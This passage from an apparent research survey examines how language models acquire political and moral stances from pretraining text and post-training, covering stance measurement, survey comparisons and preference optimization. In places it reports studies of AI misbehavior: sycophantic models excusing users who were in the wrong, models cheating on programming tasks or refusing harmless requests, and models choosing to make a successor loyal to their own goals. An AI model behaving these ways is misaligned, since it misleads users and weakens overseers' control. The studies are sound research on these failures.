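Here each competitor is one model answering in one language, and it wins if its answer is more favorable to China. The researchers estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of winning at about 40 times those of the average model, which means its answer would be more favorable than the average model's about 98% of the time. Its developer works under Chinese regulation, so this result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the training text and how much from the company's own decisions. The differences between American models' answers in different languages are better evidence about the text, since China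 doesn't regulate those models' developers.

Refusals complicate the newer results. In the original studies, the judge evaluated refusals like any other answer, and they usually lost to substantive ones. The replication drops any question the model refused in either language. In the team's *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. The dropped questions may well be the most sensitive ones, so examiners should report refusals separately for each language.

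Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state-coordinated phrases than older ones did. Part of that increase could come from a change in method, because *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were given different instructions so that they would continue the text instead of commenting on it. Comparisons within each model are more reliable, and in those the models still complete the state-coordinated phrases at least as often as general web text.

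Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past. The scripted articles were meant for newspaper readers. A government that now also wants to reach chatbot users could publish more text that is free to read, with consistent wording across many sites. To look for this, developers can search each new version of a corpus for distinctive official phrases and track how often they occur in each language and on which kinds of site.

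## Measuring a model's values and comparing them with its corpus

To find out whose norms a model learned, researchers measure the model's stances and compare them with a survey of people or with the corpus itself. Both measurements are easy to get wrong, and even a close match between a model and its corpus doesn't prove that the model's stances came from the corpus.

### From questions to a stance score

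The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Choose questions on which people disagree, and decide in advance what each answer would count as supporting.
2. Write several wordings of each question, including some that reverse its meaning.
3. Ask each wording many times, in a new conversation each time, at a temperature that lets less likely answers appear.
4. Convert each answer to a stance, such as 1 for agreement, 0 for neutral and −1 for disagreement.
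5. Reverse the sign for the reversed wordings and average the results.
6. Compare the averages with those of a reference population or of the corpus.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which they revised in 2026, measured models' stances on an unusually large scale. They took 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries find a party they agree with. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. The researchers combined these with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They then calculated a model's stance on each policy:

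stance = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ) / n

Here r is the model's response to a statement, from −1 (it always disagrees) to 1 (it always agrees), and a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. Suppose a model agrees with free childcare in 80% of its answers and disagrees in 20%, so r is 0.6. It agrees with cutting unemployment benefits in 30% and disagrees in 70%, so r is −0.4. Agreeing with the cuts means opposing a larger welfare state, so a is −1 for that statement, and the model's stance on expanding the welfare state is (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5.

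Reversed wordings help expose a model that agrees with everything. With equal numbers of ordinary and reversed wordings, its answers cancel out to a score of 0. With four ordinary and two reversed, a simple average gives it 0.33, which looks like mild support. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a model that is always neutral gets the same score as one that agrees half the time and disagrees the other half. Examiners should therefore report how often the model takes each stance as well as its score.

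### Comparing a model with a survey

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared a model from Anthropic with people in many countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options with the shares of people in a country who chose them. The similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

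distance(P, Q) = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

P and Q are the two sets of answers, and M is their average. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. The distance is 0 if both sets have the same proportion of each answer and 1 if they have no answers in common.

One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the entropy is 0.103 for the model and 0.978 for Americans. Averaging the two distributions gives the economy 21.3%, with an entropy of 0.747. The distance is then √(0.747 − 0.052 − 0.489), or about 0.45, and the similarity is 0.55. The table gives the same calculation for two other countries and an imaginary program that answers by tossing a coin.

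| Country | Chose the economy | Similarity to the model | Similarity to a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

Of these three countries, the model's responses are closest to those of the United States. That fits the overall result, in which its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But on this question it doesn't match any country very closely, because it assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, while people in every country were divided.

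A higher average similarity can also hide answers that caricature a population. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers generally became more like that country's. When answering as a Russian, however, it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians chose.

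### Base models that answer at random

By this measure, the coin-tossing program's answers closely resemble Turkish ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that real models can produce the same false resemblance. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey about matters such as health insurance, work and education. The order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers, and many models favored whichever option was labeled A.

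When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answer options, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question, so they seemed to represent whichever group of people had the most evenly divided answers. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

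*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, a 2025 comparison of models with national cultures, found a related problem in more recent models. When they answered on behalf of different countries, their answers were all close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Countries near the middle will then look well represented even if the model has learned nothing specific about them. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the options and reporting how closely random answers would match each group.

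A base model may also fail to answer survey questions, since it was trained to continue text. Replying in a forum thread is closer to what it learned to do, so researchers can give it the start of a thread and classify the stance of the reply it writes.

### Wording and forced choices

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. The quiz asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements, with no neutral option, and places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers introduced the statements in ten ways that mean almost the same thing, such as asking for the model's "opinion" or its "view".

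These changes moved OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a greater distance than the quiz put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B, an open model, to 14. Both stayed on the libertarian left throughout, so their general direction was more reliable than their exact position. *Only a Little to the Left*, a 2025 study of 11 models, also found that measures of political bias often changed with the prompt, and that this quiz exaggerated the bias of some models.

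Most earlier studies had instructed models to pick one of the four options. When Röttger and colleagues dropped that instruction, even the model that chose an option most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time, and four of the ten models never chose one. In a sample of 100 such answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice excludes those balanced answers, which may be what a user would see. The models' positions changed again when the researchers asked for open-ended answers.

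*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the forced format by arguing that longer answers would have required too much computation, since its 2025 experiments involved millions of responses. The format is reasonable for comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions, but its results are weak evidence of what either version will tell users. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the kinds of question people ask in a particular application and limiting conclusions to that application.

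Survey results may not extend to other subjects either. A model that agrees with Danes about taxes may disagree with them about raising children. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether results hold when the test's design changes. They found significant limitations in current methods.

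### Using a model as the judge

Open-ended questions don't force a model to choose from fixed options, but someone has to classify the stance of each answer. With 239 statements and 2,160 answers to each, that would take more than half a million classifications per model, so researchers often use another language model to do this, which may have leanings of its own. In 2024, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* examined reward models trained to recognize true statements and found a left-leaning bias that stylistic quirks in the training data mostly did not explain.

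Suppose that of a model's 100 answers, 30 support a policy, 40 are neutral and 30 oppose it, so its true average stance is 0. If the judge misclassifies a quarter of the neutral answers as support, the measured stance rises to 0.10. This error wouldn't affect a second model that never gives neutral answers, so the judge can make two models with the same average stance appear different.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes several precautions against this. Four models judged the answers, usually by majority vote, and no model judged its own. The researchers also labeled 100 answers for stance by hand, and the judges' labels matched these well (an F1 score of 91.2%). The human labels are the most important safeguard, because four models can share a bias. Examiners should also report errors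 separately for answers on each side of an issue, since a high overall score can hide a judge that is much better at recognizing one side.

### Political text in six training sets

Ceron and colleagues used stance scores to compare three families of models with their training data. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia because developers had published the data and the families' main corpora did not overlap. For OLMo 3, they also had data from later stages of training. They randomly sampled documents from the large pretraining sets, left out code and mathematics, and analyzed about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six sets.

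Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. The stance of a corpus on a policy is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, Falcon2's corpus, 839 sampled documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. The table's last column shows how strongly the corpus's eight stances correlate with the model's at the same stage.

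| Training set | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
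| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, although the great majority of documents were neutral. The models mostly leaned left too, and tended to favor social welfare, international cooperation, environmental protection and minority rights, and to oppose free-market policies, spending cuts and limits on migration. Most of the corpora and most of the models had only weak stances on law and order.

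The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs, including an additional comparison of the finished OLMo 3 assistant with the preference data (0.93). The correlation was already strong in the base versions of OLMo 3 and Falcon2. For Pythia it was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the model's many invalid answers. Pythia slightly favored restricting migration, while documents in its corpus slightly opposed it.

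### What eight issues can show

Falcon2's correlation of 0.88 is based on only eight points. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon2 and −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia.

Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the stances. If a corpus had stances of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 on three issues and a model had 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the correlation would be 1, even though the model is half as partisan.

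The left usually supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four. Suppose a model leaned left equally on every issue, with a stance of 0.3 on the first four and −0.3 on the others. Its stances would not reflect how strongly its corpus leans on each issue, yet the published counts for RefinedWeb would give it a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus, slightly higher than Falcon2's. Much of the reported correlation may therefore reflect only that both the corpora and the models lean left.

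The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. A model would match another family's corpus nearly as well as its own, so the results can't show which text a model learned from. A better test would focus on policies where the corpora differ. The Pile and RefinedWeb, for example, differ significantly from OLMo 3's pretraining data on foreign policy and free markets, and researchers could check whether the models differ in the same way.

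The classifiers also add uncertainty. In a test on news articles, the two models together found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Missing more of the left-leaning articles would make the corpora look less left-leaning than they are. But the models also labeled 14% of neutral news articles as political. They must make this mistake less often on ordinary web pages, since they labeled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. Even so, if they wrongly labeled 1% of its neutral pages as left-leaning, those pages would make up about a quarter of all the pages labeled left-leaning. The second validation set included blogs and other web pages but no neutral documents, so it can't be used to measure this error.

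As a check that relies less on the classifiers, the researchers counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets were classified as left-leaning, so an equal number of documents from each outlet would have produced 79%. The check supports the direction of the imbalance but gives little evidence of its size.

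Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more questions and compared the models with people too. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The answers of two versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated with their pretraining corpus at 0.63 and 0.57, but not significantly with American public opinion. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a correlation over eight broad policies, because opinions on individual cases are less likely to follow one pattern.

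But here too, most models also correlated with corpora that their developers hadn't used. Xu and colleagues warn against simply picking the largest correlation. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a corpus thought to resemble its own and at 0.48 with Democratic voters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Changing the corpus and measuring again

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "associative rather than causal". Showing that a corpus changes a model's stances requires changing the corpus, as in the experiment with scripted Chinese news.

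In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compared language models' values with the political conversation they were trained on. They gave two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra pretraining on six collections of similar size. Three came from Reddit and three from news sites, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. They first removed posts that a classifier judged hateful, so that any shift would come from ordinary political text.

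Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models toward that leaning on the Political Compass Test. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score more than twice as far as news did, perhaps because people on Reddit argue more about social issues. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

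The quiz has all the faults described above, but the direction of a shift between the same test before and after training is more credible than any single score. Feng and colleagues also found effects outside the quiz when they trained the altered versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts did slightly better on hate aimed at Black people than the one trained on right-leaning posts (89.8% compared with 88.0%), and slightly worse on hate aimed at white people (85.1% compared with 86.9%). If a platform used such a detector for moderation, one community's norms could influence which posts remain available to train later models.

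Elbouanani and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on newer models. They further trained copies of Qwen3 on articles about the same 52,304 subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Simulated users with different political outlooks then debated each copy for five turns. The researchers gave left-wing and right-wing users the same positions to defend and measured how often the model accepted their arguments.

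After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In a model four times as large, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. Both sets of articles covered the same subjects, so the choice of subjects can't explain the difference. But the articles may differ in tone and style as well as in politics, and that could also affect which arguments a model accepts.

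Tone seems to matter. *Assert, don't describe* reports 2026 experiments with collections of 100 passages about animal welfare, in which moral judgments shifted a model more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. The number of documents on each side may therefore be a poor guide to their influence. A hundred angry comments could influence a model more than a hundred careful descriptions, even if a classifier gives them all the same stance.

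These experiments all trained an existing model further, which may exaggerate the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* avoids this problem by changing the pretraining data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding text in which AI systems behave well reduced the models' rate of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. The experiment tested AI conduct rather than political opinions, but it shows that changing a pretraining corpus can have a large effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance of opinions in post-training data and found that models can exaggerate an imbalance.

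*Rewriting History* describes a 2025 procedure for developers who can't afford to pretrain a model twice. The developer starts from a copy of the model saved partway through training, edits the relevant documents in the next batch of text, repeats that part of the training and compares the result with the original. To test the effect of one side's comments about looking through a partner's phone, for example, a developer could replace them with neutral comments of the same length and leave the rest of the batch unchanged. If the model's stance on looking through a partner's phone shifts and its stances on unrelated subjects don't, the replaced comments are the likely cause.

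## What training after imitation changes

Most people only talk to assistants, which are base models that a developer has trained further. This post-training can weaken, strengthen or replace the norms the base model learned from online conversation. The outcome depends largely on which subjects the post-training examples cover and who wrote them.

### Fine-tuning and preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning with new demonstrators. The model now imitates whoever wrote the example answers, rather than the people who argued on forums. Those answers may come from a paid writer, a volunteer or another language model.

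In the older form of preference optimization, developers use pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train a reward model, like the one Scott and Roberts trained on Reddit votes, and then train the language model to earn higher scores. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

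where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a fine-tuned model approves of looking through a partner's phone in 68% of its answers and disapproves in 32%. If disapproving answers earn 1 point more and β is 1, the odds of disapproval rise by a factor of 2.72 and its share becomes 56%. With β at 0.5, the share becomes 78%. But if both answers earn the same reward, the shares stay at 68% and 32%, however many comparisons the developer collects.

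Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It minimizes

−log σ( β log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

Here p₀ is an answer's probability under the starting model, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with each answer's probability measured against its p₀. A variant called SimPO drops the starting model and instead compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, with a fixed target margin between them.

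### How early stances change

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages of training. They used prompts written by people in 75 countries to prepare 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as abortion and the death penalty. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged the stance of the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

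Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with an assistant, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

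The example answers had similar leanings. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People wrote WildChat's questions, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote Alpaca's answers. The new models therefore copied the values of older models. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals and 38% presented a balance of views. People mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but a model trained on WildChat also learned neutrality on immigration from the habit of declining that OpenAI had taught GPT-3.5.

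Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization with two popular datasets and concluded that it caused "minimal to no value drift", but their figures are more mixed. On one of the datasets, SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 they attribute to fine-tuning on Alpaca, and raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. In the same comparison, DPO raised support by no more than 0.07 on any of the three subjects, though it made neutral answers somewhat rarer.

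The researchers convincingly explain the small shifts. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance and differ in style or length, so the comparisons carry little information about values. To test this, the researchers had a larger model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Training the small Llama model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 0.53, and training it to prefer the opposing ones raised its opposition by 0.46. On abortion the shifts were 0.84 and 0.90. PPO barely changed the stance on immigration, but it had more effect when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

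Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models. It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but none of the later training. On safety tests, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests or cheats on a programming task, the resulting models behaved much like the finished ones. The team cautions that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The tests also covered behavior rather than opinions.

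In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that filtering out the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly, given how much influence fine-tuning seems to have. A developer who dislikes a norm in a finished model therefore can't count on removing it by deleting the answers that display it.

### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning sets the values

Evidence also suggests that a model's values are in place before post-training begins. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's political stances leaned the same way in the base model and every later version, and differed only in strength. The two studies emphasize different things, which is why this finding seems to contradict the claim that fine-tuning sets the values. Suppose a base model answers questions about a policy as in the first row below, and a developer fine-tunes one copy on cautious answers and another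 on agreeable ones.

| Model | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 55% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Tuned on cautious answers | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Tuned on agreeable answers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |

Neutral answers rise by 30 points in one copy, and supportive answers rise by 30 points in the other. Tracking each stance separately shows these large changes, but the direction of the average stays the same because all three models lean toward support. Users would still notice the difference, since one copy usually avoids the question and the other usually takes a side.

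This removes much of the conflict but not all of it. The experiment with opposing answers on abortion shows that post-training can also determine which way a model leans when the examples are one-sided enough. OLMo 3's post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining data, but more strongly, so the finished model could have taken its direction from either. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers need to use data that lean in opposite directions at the two stages, or apply the same post-training to different base models.

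Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model usually begins as a language model, so its scores may reflect values it already had. The researchers had ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model on each family. The Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

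The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The pretrained language models differed in the same way. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

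One-word answers are weak evidence of how an assistant would advise someone, and they can't link "Love" to any particular group of writers. But the results show that differences between base models can persist after training on identical preference data, and that pretraining can also influence an assistant through the model that scores its answers.

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven base models already represented all five in distinguishable ways, and that post-training altered these representations selectively. This is evidence of moral knowledge more than of moral preference, because a model has to recognize an appeal to loyalty to write either for or against one.

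### What later examples leave alone

Norms from pretraining seem most likely to survive where post-training barely addresses them. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with models trained on different amounts of text about AI. All of them went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. Each model then chose between two actions in situations such as designing its own successor, where one option was to make the successor loyal to the model's own goals.

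With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included extra stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary web text. The effect of the good examples had therefore lasted through post-training. Extra text about misbehaving AI had made a base model choose the misaligned action more often (51%, compared with 45% for ordinary text), but after post-training that model did better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model with many examples of bad behavior may be easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with text from 4chan.

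The safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. Examples about deception and power might have erased more of the difference. The researchers also used small models and didn't try reinforcement learning, which is commonly used to train current assistants. The added stories covered the same situations as these test questions, which probably helped, but the base model also improved on questions that no story was written to match.

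The timing of the stories in pretraining made little difference. Without the added instruction, the rate after post-training was 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in a final stage that made up about 1% of pretraining. A developer may therefore be able to change these norms without pretraining a model again.

Post-training can also leave some prejudice uncorrected. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that assistants show little open racial prejudice when a prompt mentions race, but substantial bias when the only clue to race is a writer's use of African American English. This was especially true of models tuned with human feedback. Another study it reviews found that additional preference optimization reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Such a model may have learned which opinions people disapprove of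 stating, while keeping associations from its corpus that nobody thought to correct. Testing it only with direct questions about race would miss those associations.

### Whose opinions human feedback favored

In early assistants, human feedback could change which people a model resembled. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American survey respondents. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and the answers of 60 demographic groups.

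Most of the answers have a natural order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers counted how far a model's answers would have to move to match a group's. For a question with N options, the similarity is

1 − (average number of steps) / (N − 1)

If everyone in a group chose the first of four options, the similarity would be 0.67 for a model that always chose the second and 0 for one that always chose the fourth. The table gives the average similarities for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback.

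| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was most similar to moderates and people with low incomes, while the tuned model was most similar to liberals and people with high incomes. But the tuned model was less similar than the base model to every group in the table, including liberals. Similarity fell most for conservatives and poorer people.

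The main reason was that text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%. For example, it almost always approved of Joe Biden, while even Democrats were more divided. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto the most common opinion of liberals and moderates. The same model wrote the answers in the Alpaca dataset, so developers who used that dataset were copying a model with unusually uniform opinions.

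Part of the base model's advantage may come from the false resemblance that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in models that answer almost at random. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the options, but this does not rule out a false resemblance, because a model that answers at random would also give similar results in any order.

The shift toward liberal and educated people matched what OpenAI had published about the workers who rated answers for an earlier model. Those workers were mostly young and had college degrees, and almost none were 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models, so the choice of raters is only a possible explanation. Feedback also doesn't always have this effect. The tuned model from AI21 Labs stayed close to the same groups as its base models.

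Newer assistants have also moved away from typical human behavior. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people across many psychology experiments. Base models have become more like people with each generation, but the gap between them and their post-trained versions has widened. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language processing. Some of this difference is deliberate, since few developers want an assistant to repeat people's errors in logic.

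### Siding with the user

One norm that seems to weaken is telling strangers when they have behaved badly. On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

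A coin toss would also clear the author about half the time. The researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the author, so a model could err only in the author's favor. A fuller test would add posts where the community sided with the author, or have the other person in the conflict tell the story. A second set of questions, made up of general requests for advice, makes random error a less likely explanation. People endorsed what the asker had done in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, and the models did so much more often. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, so they mostly reflect American norms.

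Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again.

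Developers who train on users' ratings would therefore reward a chatbot for taking the user's side. This can happen even if the raters have the same morals as the people on Reddit. Someone can vote against a stranger and still prefer to hear that their own quarrel was not their fault. Unlike forum votes, which reflect what people approve of in others, users' ratings of advice also reflect how they like to be treated. The experiments did not involve training a model on such ratings, so they show that this incentive exists but not how much of the models' behavior it caused.

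*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) looks for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears in OLMo 3 by comparing each stage with the finished assistant. On moral questions, one of its scores rises from 0.15 for the base model to 0.46 after fine-tuning and 0.92 after preference optimization. A second assistant, built from the same base model but trained for extended reasoning, had already reached 0.92 after fine-tuning, and its score barely changed after that. Preference optimization thus had a much larger effect on the first assistant than on the second, which is a reason to distrust any general rule about which stage sets a model's values.

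### Political answers from chatbots in 2026

Schaul (2026) asked the models behind several chatbots more than two dozen political questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left in 7%, according to The Decoder.

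Anthropic objected that its chatbot, Claude, normally has more room to give context, and OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The 30-word limit is a weakness, much like forcing a model to choose an option in a survey. But Gemini usually fitted both sides within the limit, so it can't fully explain why other chatbots did not. Schaul also asked each question five times and found that the balance of arguments remained fairly stable.

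Here too, how often a model takes a side is separate from which side it takes. Companies evidently can build an assistant that nearly always presents both sides, but most have not. When the models took one side, they usually took the left, even in products that their makers promote as an alternative. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, which promises "conservative principles", offered left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

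One would expect this if the models' direction came from similar web text and their neutrality from each company's later choices. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies fine-tune on answers from one another's models. Schaul tested only finished products, so the results can't distinguish the two explanations. On some subjects, a company may have intervened directly. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matches Elon Musk's, which The Decoder reads as a sign of deliberate adjustment.

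The questions came from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had shown chatbots' political answers to 10,000 Americans. People preferred neutral answers to partisan ones, even when the partisan answers agreed with their own party. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred a chatbot that took their side in a personal quarrel. A developer who trained one assistant on both kinds of rating could end up with a model that is neutral about politics but takes the user's side in personal quarrels.

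## Whether the norms of online conversation are worth copying

Users' ratings may not reliably show how a chatbot should treat other people, so developers might look instead at what people write to one another. Some researchers think a model can learn a lot of everyday morality from such text, while others think averaging people's judgments is the wrong way to arrive at values.

### What people already agree about

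*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing how well models predict widely shared moral judgments, such as that taking a penny from the street is usually fine but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those on which other workers disagreed. The researchers took longer scenarios from r/AmITheAsshole, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

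In "Aligning AI With Shared Human Values", the best fine-tuned model matched 90.4% of the commonsense morality labels, but only 63.4% on examples selected to defeat superficial cues. Workers in India matched 93.9% of the labels. Their agreement is good evidence that people in different countries share many everyday norms, but the researchers had left out divisive subjects such as capital punishment and kept only examples on which labelers agreed.

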